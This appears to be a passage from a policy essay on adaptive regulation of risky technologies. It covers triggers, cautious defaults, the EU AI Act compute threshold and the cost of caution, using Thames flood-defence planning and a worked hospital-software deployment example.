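Reviewing a whole sequence in advance works only as well as people can predict its steps. A laboratory may not know what its fifth model will be able to do, and a hospital may not know what its supplier will offer in three years. Approving the whole sequence could also make later steps harder to refuse, because staff and investors would already have planned around them. A reviewer could instead approve only the next step, within a limit on total risk like the one described earlier, and reconsider the rest when new information arrives. It is unclear whether laboratories would accept such a limit, or whether anyone could measure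 risk well enough to apply it.

### Will anyone act on the trigger?

Organisations can spend years designing triggers and then ignore them. In the Dutch survey, 43% of respondents worried about keeping the programme adaptable once responsibility returned to ministries and local governments. Acting on a trigger may also depend on people who didn't choose it. The Environment Agency owns 12% of the flood defences in the Thames Estuary, so other owners have to raise most of the walls.

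The default can matter more than where the trigger is set. Suppose five managers decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of favouring a halt. If a halt needs all five to agree, it happens only 33% of the time, whereas it is almost certain if all five must agree to continue. Real managers influence each other, so the difference would usually be smaller. An adaptive speed limit has a cautious default, because the developer can't expand further until the regulator raises the cap.

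A cautious default can cause harm if stopping is dangerous. A hospital shouldn't switch off its triage software during a busy night because an audit is late. It could automatically stop extending the software to new patients, and let people who can see the consequences decide whether to remove it.

### Rules that become hard to change

A rule made early can also become locked in. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. If developers learn to produce equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Companies that have organised their work around the threshold may resist changing it. The legislators anticipated part of this problem and gave the Commission power to amend the threshold.

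Haasnoot and colleagues note that David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of controlling new technologies, recommended keeping decisions correctable, monitoring their effects extensively and staying flexible. But making rules easier to correct also makes them easier to weaken. The Thames planners limit this problem by keeping the heights of the defences fixed while they adjust the dates. A regulator could similarly keep the acceptable level of harm fixed and adjust the technical threshold as evidence changes. It could also require stronger evidence to loosen the threshold than to tighten it, although this would make an overly strict rule last longer.

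### What caution costs

In the ten-hospital example, a good system is worth 20 to society if the supplier installs it everywhere at once, but only 12 under the speed limit. Society therefore loses 8 under the limit whenever the system turns out to be good, and nobody can recover that loss later.

A well-designed plan reduces this drawback by including triggers for good news. Haasnoot and colleagues call responses to these triggers "capitalising actions", which take advantage of opportunities to improve on the original plan. In the example, the regulator should raise the cap to ten as soon as the pilot succeeds, rather than leave it at two because nothing has gone wrong.

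The best limit also depends on the risk. If the chance of a bad system were below one in seven, the regulator should let the supplier install all ten at once. If the true chance is 10% but the regulator believes it is 30% and sets the limit at two, society loses 2.4 on average compared with having no limit. If the true chance is 30% but the regulator believes it is 10% and allows all ten, society loses 8.8.

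Caution is better in that comparison only because a bad system does so much damage. If the damage to society were 1 per hospital per period instead of 3, the supplier should install the system in all ten hospitals at once, even with a 30% chance that it is bad.
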